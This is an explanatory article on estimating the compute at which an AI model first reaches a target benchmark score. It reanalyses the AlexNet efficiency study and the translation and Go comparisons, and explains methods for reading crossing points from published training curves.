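# Estimating the compute at which a model first reaches a target score

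## What is being estimated, and why does a model's total training compute overstate it?

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Despite the name, it includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 that this computation halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. For models released from 2023 to 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, which is a halving every two to three months.

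The gap between those figures matters for both policy and forecasting. Some proposals for governing AI would monitor any training run above a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that such a threshold has to come down as training becomes more efficient. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration, and found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates also disagree more about this rate than about any other input, by about a factor of ten.

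Part of that disagreement arises because developers and outside estimators give training compute figures for the whole run, and most models finish well above the score a researcher has picked for the comparison.

### Runs, compute and training curves

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During a training run, a program shows the network batches of examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a step, and the measure of error is called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, averaged over a text. If the model gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its loss on that token is ln 8, or about 2.1.

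An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Image classifiers typically train on the same photographs dozens of times, so researchers measure their training in epochs. Developers of language models count tokens instead, because these models see much of their text only once.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures speed. For an image network, training compute is the FLOP per image times the images per epoch times the number of epochs. For a language model with N parameters and D training tokens, Ho and colleagues approximate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, so a model with ten billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

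A benchmark is a fixed test, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. Developers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and can score each one. Plotting those scores against the compute used so far gives the training curve, which usually climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2024), in *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture*, trained two kinds of small image network and found that accuracy divided by the energy used so far fell as training went on. Because the curve flattens, a model that ends only slightly above a target may have used most of its compute after reaching that target.

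### Why the score stays fixed

Two methods can be compared by giving them equal compute and seeing which scores higher, or by fixing a score and seeing which needs less compute to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which set the pattern for this work, took the second approach and measured how little compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Computer scientists have long judged sorting programs in a similar way, by the work they do to reach a given result.

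They objected to comparing scores partly because accuracy, translation quality and playing strength at Go have no common scale. Even on one scale, the same five-point gain can remove very different shares of the errors. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% correct removes nearly all of them, while going from 89% to 94% removes fewer than half. A record score also combines the effects of a better method and a larger compute budget. Holding the score fixed reduces the comparison to a ratio of two FLOP counts, which can be interpreted the same way for any task.

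Counting FLOP rather than dollars keeps hardware prices out of the ratio. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a 2015 image network, fell tenfold. Entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The dollar figure also reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the machines.

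### The efficiency factor and the halving time

Let C_old be the compute that the older method needed for the target score, and C_new the compute that the newer one needed. The efficiency factor is

R = C_old / C_new.

The older model, the baseline, usually supplies the target as well, since researchers take its final score as the level to match. If the methods appeared a time Δt apart and the required compute fell at a steady exponential rate in between, then R = 2^(Δt/T), where T is the halving time. Solving for T gives

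T = Δt · ln 2 / ln R.

In an invented example, a baseline ends its run at a score of 70 after 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and two years later a newer method reaches 70 after 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute ratio is R = 8, or three halvings in 24 months, so the halving time is T = 8 months.

Some papers report a halving time and others a yearly factor, and the same formula converts between them. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a halving time of 8.4 months, or a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers tend to round up to 3. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of nine months for image classifiers, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

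A method's efficiency gain can vary with the target score. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute, on which a better method shifts the line to the left. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, which is the same at every score only if the two lines are parallel. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, a modern Transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the pace Hernandez and Brown measured could vary by around a factor of ten depending on whether the target is easy or hard, because early models might need almost any amount of compute to match a recent one.

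The direction of the comparison also matters. The note *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results from the compute that 2024 methods save in matching 2020 results, and says that people often conflate the two. The efficiency factors defined above measure the saving, which is much easier to observe because nobody has to train an enormous model with obsolete methods.

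### Crossing compute and minimum compute

C_new looks like a simple quantity, but "the compute that the newer method needed" has two readings.

The crossing compute is the training compute that a given run had used when it first reached the target score. Write C_k for the compute used up to checkpoint k, s_k for the score there, and τ for the target. Then

C_cross = min{C_k : s_k ≥ τ}.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines almost the same quantity, called time-to-threshold, which it counts in training steps and sets to infinity for a run that never reaches the threshold.

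The minimum compute to target, C_min, is the least compute a method needs to reach the target score in a run planned to end there. The method consists of the architecture, the data and the training techniques. The plan, which covers network size, run length and settings, can vary between runs.

Anyone with a training run's checkpoints can look up its crossing compute. Researchers usually have to infer minimum compute because nobody has carried out the run it refers to.

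In the invented example, the newer method's run passed 70 points at 2 × 10²³ FLOP but continued to its planned 10²⁴ FLOP, ending at 80 points. The overshoot factor is the run's total compute divided by its crossing compute, here 10²⁴ / (2 × 10²³) = 5. The last ten points took four fifths of the compute. Using the total as C_new lowers R from 8 to 1.6 and lengthens the halving time from 8 months to about 35. If the developers had continued to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, R computed this way would have fallen below 1, and the newer method would have looked worse than the older one, even though it was better at every stage.

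An overshoot factor of 5 is realistic. Hernandez and Brown learned from the developers of the original Transformer that it had matched an earlier translation system about 20% of the way through its training run.

Even the crossing compute probably overstates the minimum. The developers chose a network size and settings that suit a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and someone aiming for a score of 70 would choose differently. One such setting is the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each step moves the weights as the run progresses. *Taking the Road Less Scheduled with Adaptive Polyak Steps* (2025) explains that standard schedules require the number of steps in advance and are suboptimal for a run that stops early. If a run planned for 70 points would have needed 10²³ FLOP, R is 16 and the halving time is 6 months. The size of this second gap depends on the training recipe. *Anytime Pretraining*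 (2026) reports that a single run with a schedule that does not depend on its length stayed competitive, at many stopping points, with runs tuned separately for each.

The three quantities always stand in the same order:

C_min ≤ C_cross ≤ C_total.

The right-hand inequality is obvious. The left-hand one holds because a planner could copy the long run exactly and stop it at the crossing, so the best plan cannot need more compute than that. Chance makes this order a little less certain. Two runs with identical settings cross at different points because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. In the large-scale contest entries that *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) examined, the number of epochs to the target varied up to 45 times as much as the time per epoch. A lucky run can therefore cross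 with less compute than a planner could count on.

The baseline's total training compute may also be an overestimate. The baseline doesn't overshoot the target, which is its own final score, but its developers may have kept training long after the curve went flat. If it could have reached 70 with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10²⁴, the efficiency factor falls from 8 to 5. Excess compute in the baseline's run makes progress look faster than it was, while overshoot in the newer run makes it look slower.

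### Upper and lower limits

Often no training curve is available, only the scores and total compute of finished models. If a model scored above the target, its recipe can reach the target with that much compute or less, so its total compute is an upper limit on the minimum compute, C_min. If another model from the same recipe scored below the target, its total is a lower limit.

Suppose the developers in the example also trained a smaller model with the same recipe, and it ended at 64 points after 4 × 10²² FLOP. The minimum compute for 70 points, C_new, then lies between 4 × 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Against the baseline of 1.6 × 10²⁴, that puts R between 1.6 and 40 and the halving time between about 4.5 and 35 months, which is too wide a range to be of much use. The larger model's curve crosses 70 points at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which lowers the upper limit on C_new fivefold and narrows the halving time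 to between about 4.5 and 8 months. An upper limit on C_new gives a lower limit on R and an upper limit on the halving time.

The upper limit is more reliable than the lower limit. It requires only a correct score and a correct compute figure, because a run that reached the target must have had enough compute. The lower limit also depends on the smaller run being about as good as the recipe allows for the compute it used. If that run fell short because its developers chose a poor learning rate or a badly sized network, it is weak evidence of how much compute the recipe needs.

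A lower limit for one training recipe does not carry over to another. If one laboratory fails to reach 70 with 4 × 10²² FLOP, another may still reach it with half as much. An upper limit does carry over if the question is what anyone in the field could do by a certain date. MIRI's analysis uses upper limits this way, tracking the models that used the least compute so far "to reach or exceed" each capability level. Each point in such a series is the total compute of a finished run, which may be more than the model needed to reach that level.

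### Ways of getting at the number

Curve reading means finding the compute at which a training curve that the developers published or saved first meets the target. If no curve survives, researchers can do an early-stopped rerun, repeating the run with the same settings and stopping when it reaches the target. A replanned run, with its length, schedule and settings chosen so that it ends at the target, comes closer to the minimum compute. Interpolation uses a model family, meaning models of different sizes trained with one recipe, and estimates the compute for the target from a line fitted through their final scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly fits capability against the logarithm of training compute within each generation of Meta's LLaMA models. Where only scattered final scores exist, researchers instead set limits on the compute or treat models whose scores lie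 in the same narrow band as equal.

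## How did the AlexNet study count compute only up to the target?

Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI measured how much less compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They found that it took 44 times less in 2019 than in 2012, which they reported as a halving every 16 months. This result depends on counting each newer network's compute only up to the epoch at which it first matched AlexNet. For AlexNet itself, they counted the whole training run.

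### The target and the count

Hernandez and Brown used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a new copy of AlexNet and used its final score, 79.1% top-5 accuracy, as the target. This score means that the correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked guesses for 79.1% of the test images.

For most networks, the researchers used the example code that comes with PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. For MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two families of small networks, they used other people's open-source versions. They trained the networks for 90 epochs in batches of 256 images and mostly kept the suggested settings. To check these settings, they trained ResNet-18 with three starting learning rates and three amounts of total reduction in the learning rate, and the suggested values did best.

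The compute for each network was then

C = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs to target,

where the last term is the number of epochs after which the network first scored at least as well as AlexNet. This is the crossing compute defined earlier, with one checkpoint per epoch.

For EfficientNet-b0, the network that set the final record, the developers instead supplied the number of epochs from their own training curves. They also ran an extra experiment that shortened the warm-up, the opening phase when the learning rate climbs to its full value, from five epochs to one. EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's level in four epochs, so the usual warm-up would have lasted longer than all the training being counted.

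### Checking the published figures

An appendix table lists the epochs, the FLOP per image and the resulting compute for 16 networks. AlexNet uses 0.77 billion FLOP per image, so 90 epochs of 1.28 million images take 8.87 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The table gives 266.1, which in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP is exactly three times as much.

The factor of three comes from how training works. The per-image figure covers only the forward pass, in which the network computes its guess. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as much again, as Erdil and Besiroglu explain in their own method for estimating compute. Hernandez and Brown's printed formula leaves the factor out, but their results include it. In units of 10¹⁵ FLOP:

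- AlexNet: 90 × 0.77 × 1.28 × 3 = 266.1
- ResNet-50: 8 × 3.86 × 1.28 × 3 = 118.6
- ShuffleNet v2: 20 × 0.14 × 1.28 × 3 = 10.8
- EfficientNet-b0: 4 × 0.39 × 1.28 × 3 = 6.0

The column heading gives a different unit, the teraflop/s-day, which is the work done in a day by a machine running at 10¹² FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. AlexNet's training took 3.1 of these units, the figure listed in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of efficiency records that accompanied the study. With that heading, every entry in the column is therefore 86 times too large. The error doesn't affect ratios between entries, including the 44, but any absolute figure copied from the table in that unit would be wrong.

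A smaller discrepancy comes from how FLOP are counted. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ShuffleNet V2*, count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which gives their network 146 million operations per image. Hernandez and Brown use 0.14 billion for the same network, so they must be counting the same way. If additions and multiplications are counted separately, AlexNet's training took about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, reasonably close to the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ that Erdil and Besiroglu use. This discrepancy also cancels, provided that every network in the comparison is counted the same way.

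### What whole runs would have shown

Because the FLOP per image and the epochs are listed separately, we can calculate what the study would have found if it had counted all 90 epochs for every network. The last column below gives these results, and the other columns follow Hernandez and Brown's figures.

| Network | Epochs to target | Billion FLOP per image | Compute to target (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Efficiency factor, to target | Efficiency factor, 90 epochs |
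|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 118.6 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 | 2.0 |

ResNet-50 reached the target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy with less than half of AlexNet's compute. Over a full run it uses 1,334 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, five times as much as AlexNet, and ends at 92.8%, nearly 14 points above the target. Comparing only full-run totals would therefore make ResNet-50 look like the less efficient way to reach 79.1%. GoogLeNet also uses more compute than AlexNet over a full run but less to reach the target.

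When every network runs for the same 90 epochs, the epochs cancel and the ratio depends only on the FLOP per image. The last column therefore compares how much compute each network uses per image, not how fast it learns. This leaves out most of the gain for EfficientNet-b0, whose factor of 44 is the product of a factor of about 22 from needing fewer epochs and a factor of only 2 from using less compute per image.

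OpenAI's list dates AlexNet to June 2012 and ShuffleNet v2 to June 2018, 73 months apart. Over that period, an efficiency factor of 25 gives a halving time of 73 / log₂ 25, or just under 16 months, while a factor of 5.5 gives nearly 30 months. The whole-run series would also have stopped improving after ShuffleNet v1 in 2017, because neither of the later record holders uses less compute per image.

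Assuming 90 epochs is generous to EfficientNet-b0. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), a study of what good image networks have in common, lists the published run at 350 epochs, or about 524 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That is twice AlexNet's total, and the overshoot factor is 350 / 4, or about 88. Using the published run's total, the most efficient network in the AlexNet study would look half as efficient as AlexNet, and there would be no halving time to report.

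### Why so many networks crossed at epoch 31

Hernandez and Brown ran into a difficulty early on with stopping the count at the target. In their first runs, many networks matched AlexNet after exactly 31 epochs. It would be odd for networks with such different designs to all learn at the same speed.

The cause was the learning-rate schedule. The usual recipe holds the learning rate constant for 30 epochs and then cuts it tenfold. While the rate is high, each step moves the weights a long way and accuracy stays mediocre. After the cut, the weights settle and accuracy jumps within an epoch. If the target falls within that jump, almost any network reaches it at epoch 31, so the number of epochs reflects when the recipe's author chose to cut the rate.

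Hernandez and Brown replaced the stepped learning rate schedule with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet, which kept the schedule from its original paper. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in the networks' final accuracy. They illustrate the change with ResNet-50, which would have used 460 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 1.7 times AlexNet's total, if it had reached the target at epoch 31 under the stepped schedule. With the smooth schedule, it reached the target after 8 epochs, using 0.45 times AlexNet's total, although the full training run was the same length and the final score was about the same.

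So a change that looks cosmetic can alter the compute at which a model first reaches the target severalfold. Hernandez and Brown took the smoother curves as a hopeful sign that a schedule good for the final score may also be fairly good for lower scores along the way. Their evidence is the shape of the curves after one change, and they did not search for the schedule that would reach 79.1% soonest.

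Rounding to whole epochs also matters when the counts are this small. EfficientNet-b0 reached the target after four epochs, for a published gain of 44. The gain would have been 59 if it had taken three epochs and 36 if it had taken five. Over the 84 months between the listed dates of AlexNet and EfficientNet, those two gains give halving times of about 14 and 16 months. (The published gain gives 15.4 months by the same calculation, slightly less than the 16 that Hernandez and Brown report.) Chance alone could easily move a crossing by an epoch, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much crossings vary.

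### AlexNet's own tail

The baseline had the opposite problem, because AlexNet kept training long after its learning curve had flattened. Hernandez and Brown report in a footnote that their AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs. The remaining 28 epochs, 31% of the compute, added 0.3 points. If the original developers had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 44 × 62/90, or about 30. Hernandez and Brown noted this limitation but didn't correct for it, because any correction would have made the measurement much harder to explain.

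AlexNet's schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, so the second cut comes right after epoch 60, and the network was practically finished by epoch 62. The baseline's compute therefore depends on its schedule, much as the crossings at epoch 31 did, but here nobody applied smoothing.

A tenth of a point also matters a lot on a curve this flat. The paper lists a final score of 79.0% for Hernandez and Brown's own AlexNet and 79.1% for PyTorch's published one. That gap is a third of what the network gained in its last 28 epochs. It would make almost no difference for the newer networks, which cross the target on steep parts of their curves.

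Reducing the efficiency factor from 44 to 30 lengthens the halving time only from 15.4 to 17 months, because the halving time depends on the logarithm of the factor. The reduction removes a little over half a halving out of five and a half. Counting whole runs is much worse because it removes more than two halvings from the ShuffleNet v2 comparison and makes the number of halvings in the EfficientNet comparison negative.

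### Is 44 a conservative figure?

Hernandez and Brown believed that their estimate of 44 was more likely too low than too high. They gave several reasons, which later writers tend to leave out when they repeat the conclusion.

Their main reason is that only AlexNet had been optimised for AlexNet-level performance. Researchers tune a network for its score at the end of training, and nobody designs ResNet-50 to reach 79.1% as quickly as possible. Tuning the newer networks for the early part of the run could therefore only increase the gain. This is correct as far as it goes, and their own trial supports it, since a shrunken ResNet-50 was 2.1 times as efficient at this target as the full-sized one. But they assume that AlexNet itself could not have reached the target with less compute.

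AlexNet's original run probably used more compute than it needed to reach its score. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) trained a slightly smaller version of AlexNet on reduced images under several learning-rate schedules. With the traditional stepped schedule, it got 47.1% of the images right on its first guess after 320,000 steps. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, it reached 49.3% in the same number of steps and 46.6% in half as many. Interpolating between those two results suggests that the linear schedule would have matched 47.1% after about 190,000 steps, or roughly 60% of the original run. If the full-sized AlexNet behaves the same way, its compute falls to around 160 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, the gain falls from 44 to 26, and the halving time lengthens to about 18 months. These figures are rough because they rely on results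 from a smaller network and a different accuracy measure.

*Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks* (2015) provides some evidence on the other side. It tested schedules in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. On AlexNet, accuracy at the end of each cycle was similar to that of the standard schedule, which is a sign, according to the paper, that the standard rates were already well set. The two findings are compatible, because a run can use well-chosen learning rates and still be longer than necessary.

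In Hernandez and Brown's comparison, the newer networks had already had some help with early learning. All the newer networks they trained themselves got the smooth schedule, and EfficientNet-b0 got its shortened warm-up, while AlexNet got neither. After trying larger and smaller versions, they also judged ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 to be close to the right size for the target, which limits how much resizing could add for the two networks that matter most. Careful tuning of both AlexNet and the newer networks could quite possibly still give a reduction in compute of more than 44 times, but the argument from tuning does not show that it would.

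Hernandez and Brown also understood their copy of AlexNet to have a better method of setting the initial weights than the 2012 original. They counted 90 epochs of training for AlexNet regardless, so a better start could not reduce its compute. It could only raise its final score, and with it the target that the newer networks had to meet. That effect would be conservative, as they say, but there is no sign of a boost in the final score. Their copy finished four points below the 83.0% in the original paper. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because they tested each network on one central crop of each picture and were unsure whether the original paper had done the same.

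Erdil and Besiroglu leave re-implementations out of their own data. They argue that a re-implemented AlexNet benefits from years of improvements in graphics-chip software, so the comparison misses some progress. They offer this as one reason their halving time is 9 months while Hernandez and Brown's is 16. The argument is doubtful for a study that counts FLOP, because better software lets a chip do the same operations in less time without changing their number. Better software would affect the compute figures if they came from hours of chip time, but Erdil and Besiroglu say they calculated compute for their dataset from network design, dataset size and epochs, which is also how Hernandez and Brown did it.

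Hernandez and Brown's remaining reasons are about hardware. Newer chips can train with less precise numbers, spend less of their time idle, and run better code. These gains are real, but they affect quantities such as time or cost, which a FLOP count doesn't measure, so they cannot show that the FLOP ratio is too low.

Even for time and cost, the correction may go in the opposite direction. The cheap networks in the table save FLOP by splitting up convolutions, the operations that slide small filters across an image. Ma and colleagues found that this is inefficient on graphics chips. When they split a layer's channels into eight groups and held the total FLOP constant, the layer ran at less than half the speed. Much of the time is spent moving data in and out of memory, which a FLOP count doesn't include. They also cite an earlier technique that removed 75% of the FLOP but ran slower on a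 graphics chip than the original.

*Designing Network Design Spaces* shows the same mismatch between FLOP and time in training. A network with 22% fewer FLOP per image than ResNet-50 took 17% longer to train for 100 epochs on the same eight chips. Hernandez and Brown wrote that FLOP had usually been the bottleneck in their work, so the mismatch may have seemed unimportant to them. It is probably larger for the record-setting networks in the AlexNet study than for ordinary ones.

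EfficientNet-b0 also came from a search that directly rewarded a low FLOP count. According to *EfficientNet* (2019), a program tried many designs and scored each one by its accuracy times (F/T)^(−0.07), where F is its FLOP per image and T is a budget of 400 million. Halving the FLOP raised the score as much as a 5% relative increase in accuracy, approximately. Such a network will do well in any comparison that counts FLOP, and the 6.0 × 10¹⁵ figure excludes the compute spent on the search. Hernandez and Brown state that their figures cover only the final run and that searches of this kind widen the gap between that run's compute and the total compute used in development.

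Their broadest reason is that AlexNet itself was a large advance. No earlier system had reached its score, and scaling one up to do so might have taken an enormous amount of compute. The study starts counting at AlexNet, so it leaves out that advance. This is a fair point about progress in image recognition as a whole, but an efficiency factor measured from AlexNet onwards was never meant to include the compute that older methods would have needed to match newer results.

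### A harder target

Newer methods often gain more at high scores, so Hernandez and Brown repeated the measurement with ResNet-50's final score, 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version of b0, took 71 epochs to reach it. They estimated a 10-fold gain over four years, with a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised that the halving time was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet.

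The agreement is uncertain because the published figures for this second target are inconsistent. A factor of 10 in 48 months gives a halving time of about 14 months. However, OpenAI's list of records gives the compute for the two networks as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, a ratio of 23, although the factor listed beside them is 10. A factor of 23 gives a halving time of about 11 months. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the pace depends on the score.

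Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model suggests that the compute needed to reach a target score halves faster when the target is higher. The halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy (the share of images on which the first guess is right), 6.7 months for 80%, and 5.4 months for 84%. It then falls to 0.7 months for 88%, which is close to the best score any network in their data had reached. Most of the tenfold spread they warn about comes from that last step, where the model extrapolates how much compute a 2012 method would need to reach a score it might never reach. For targets well within the range of older networks, how compute up to the target is counted seems to matter more than which target is chosen.

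### Publishing the curves

OpenAI planned to keep tracking efficiency records in a public list, starting with image recognition and translation, and invited other researchers to submit theirs. The list last changed on 1 June 2020, seven weeks after it was created. Epoch AI now tracks efficiency gains across the field.

Hernandez and Brown also asked researchers to publish training curves alongside compute totals, so that anyone could find out, without retraining a model, when it first reached the target. Their own figure of four epochs for EfficientNet-b0 came from the model's developers and does not appear in the paper that introduced it. Their estimates for translation and Go rely on similar information about how far through training the target was reached.

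## How is a crossing point read from a published training curve?

Papers that introduce an AI system often plot its score against training steps, epochs or samples, and a researcher can read the crossing compute from the plot if the target lies within its range. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, read published curves to find how much practice each program needed to reach fixed scores in Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

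### From a plot to a FLOP count

The first step is to find a training curve, preferably as a log of scores rather than a figure. MLPerf is an industry contest in which companies train standard models to a fixed score as fast as they can. Entrants must publish logs of the model's scores at prescribed intervals (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*). DAWNBench entrants had to report accuracy after every epoch, according to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*. Anyone can use records like these to look up when a model reached a target lower than the contest's own. For other models, the only record may be a figure in the original paper, or in a later paper that plots older methods beside a new one. For example, Dorner took the Atari curves of six older programs from the paper on a seventh, called Rainbow.

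The curve and the target must use the same measure, obtained in the same way. In machine translation the usual measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), which describes an early neural translation system known as Seq2Seq, reports 34.81 for English to French. That score came from five networks combined, and the best single network got 30.59. A later system would pass 30.59 much sooner than 34.81, and the fair baseline for that crossing would be the compute of one network instead of five.

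The later system's score can depend on a similar choice, whether to average the weights of several checkpoints. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports results for weights averaged over the last five checkpoints of the base model and the last 20 of the big one. A curve of individual checkpoints may end below the averaged result, and will then tend to reach a target score later than the averaged weights would.

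A researcher who has only a picture of the curve must digitise it by marking two known values on each axis, clicking along the curve and converting pixel positions into numbers. The relative error is larger for earlier crossings. If a plot 500 pixels wide covers 200 million video frames, each pixel spans 400,000 frames, so a two-pixel slip changes a crossing at 100 million frames by less than 1% but a crossing at 2 million frames by 40%. The programs that learn fastest matter most to the trend, and they cross closest to the left edge. Dorner could not get a usable reading for three programs in one simulated task for this reason.

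Axis labels can also be ambiguous. Dorner dropped several papers whose axes counted "iterations" or "learner steps" without making clear how much experience each one involved. For another paper, Dorner assumed the axis was in thousands, because otherwise the program would have been several orders of magnitude better than anything before it, and its developers would surely have mentioned that.

Training curves are noisy, so a curve may reach the target score several times, and the researcher needs a rule for choosing the crossing point. The first-touch rule takes the first plotted point at or above the target. A smoothing rule takes the first point at which a moving average of the score reaches the target. A stricter rule takes the first point from which the score stays at or above the target.

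The choice of target can also decide which of two fluctuating curves looks better. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) compared two runs of ResNet-50 that ended with error rates of 24.0% and 24.4%. The curves crossed repeatedly, even when they showed only the best score so far, so the target determined which run needed less compute. In Hernandez and Brown's data, by contrast, GoogLeNet was ahead of AlexNet at every amount of compute, so a different target would change only the size of its gain.

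Most crossings fall between two plotted points, so the researcher has to interpolate. If a model scored 68 after 10²³ FLOP and 71 after 3 × 10²³, linear interpolation puts the crossing of 70 at 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while interpolating on the logarithm of compute puts it at 2.1 × 10²³. The second figure is usually closer, because a training curve flattens as compute increases, so a straight line between two points on it lies below the curve and reaches the target too late.

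The last task is to convert training steps to FLOP. If every step uses the same compute, the crossing compute is the run's total compute times the share of steps completed at the crossing. But some DAWNBench entrants trained on small images first and larger ones later. If the images were 128 pixels wide for the first half of the steps and 224 for the second, and compute per step grew in proportion to image area, the first half would use only about a quarter of the run's FLOP. Programs that learn a game by playing themselves also use compute to generate the games, which a count of weight updates leaves out.

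The crossing point also depends on the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. In MLPerf, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs to reach its target with batches of 4,000 images and more than 80 with batches of 16,000, which Mattson and colleagues put at 30% more computation. Companies use large batches to spread the work over more chips, so the curve from a run optimised for speed may reach the target after more computation than the same model would need on fewer chips.

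### Translation and Go

Hernandez and Brown did not have to digitise a plot for translation, because the Transformer's developers had told them that its base model matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through training. They put Seq2Seq's compute at 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the base model's whole run at 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The efficiency factor is then

R = 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61.

Without the 20%, it would be 12. They made the same kind of estimate for Google's GNMT translation system and for DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The table gives their figures for the compute up to the match, and the figures that whole runs would have given.

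| Comparison | Years apart | Share of run at match | Efficiency factor, whole run | Efficiency factor, to match | Halving time, whole run | Halving time, to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq and Transformer (base) | 3 | 20% | 12 | 61 | 10 months | 6 months |
| GNMT and Transformer (big) | 1 | 68% | 6 | 9 | 4.6 months | 3.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 1 | 56% | 4.4 | 8 | 5.6 months | 4 months |

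Counting compute only up to the match adds log₂ of the overshoot factor to the number of halvings. For Seq2Seq, this adds 2.3 halvings to the 3.6 over three years. The halving time is not very sensitive to where in the run the match came. It would be 5.7 months at 15% of the run and 6.4 months at 25%. The dates matter about as much, since the two papers appeared 33 months apart and using that interval instead of 36 months gives a halving time of 5.6 months.

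The target is a bigger worry. Hernandez and Brown's appendix doesn't specify whether "Seq2Seq-level" means the joint score of the five networks or the score of the best single one, or whether the 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP covers one network or all five. If the target was the joint score and the compute covers one network, the factor of 61 is five times too small. If the target was the single network's score and the compute covers all five, the factor is five times too large. Either error would be as large as the correction from the 20%.

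The GNMT entry also contains an error. Its explanation of the 68% is that the base Transformer had reached Seq2Seq's level by then, which contradicts the 20% given just above it. This is probably a copying error, because the calculation uses the big model's compute and GNMT's. If the 68% described the base model matching GNMT, the factor would be 62 instead of 9.

*Attention Is All You Need* estimates the Transformer's training FLOP by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed per chip. The big model trained for 3.5 days on eight chips, so its 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP implies an assumed speed of about 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip. If the chips ran slower than that, the model used less compute than stated. The 4.4 figure for Go is also an estimate, taken from an earlier OpenAI analysis.

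Hernandez and Brown warn against reading the Go result as a trend, because it covers about a year of work by a single group. They give the same warning about Dota, a video game for which OpenAI retrained its program two months later with a fifth of the compute. Part of that reduction did not come from better methods, since the original program spent ten months adapting to a game that its makers changed about every two weeks.

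### Atari games and simulated robots

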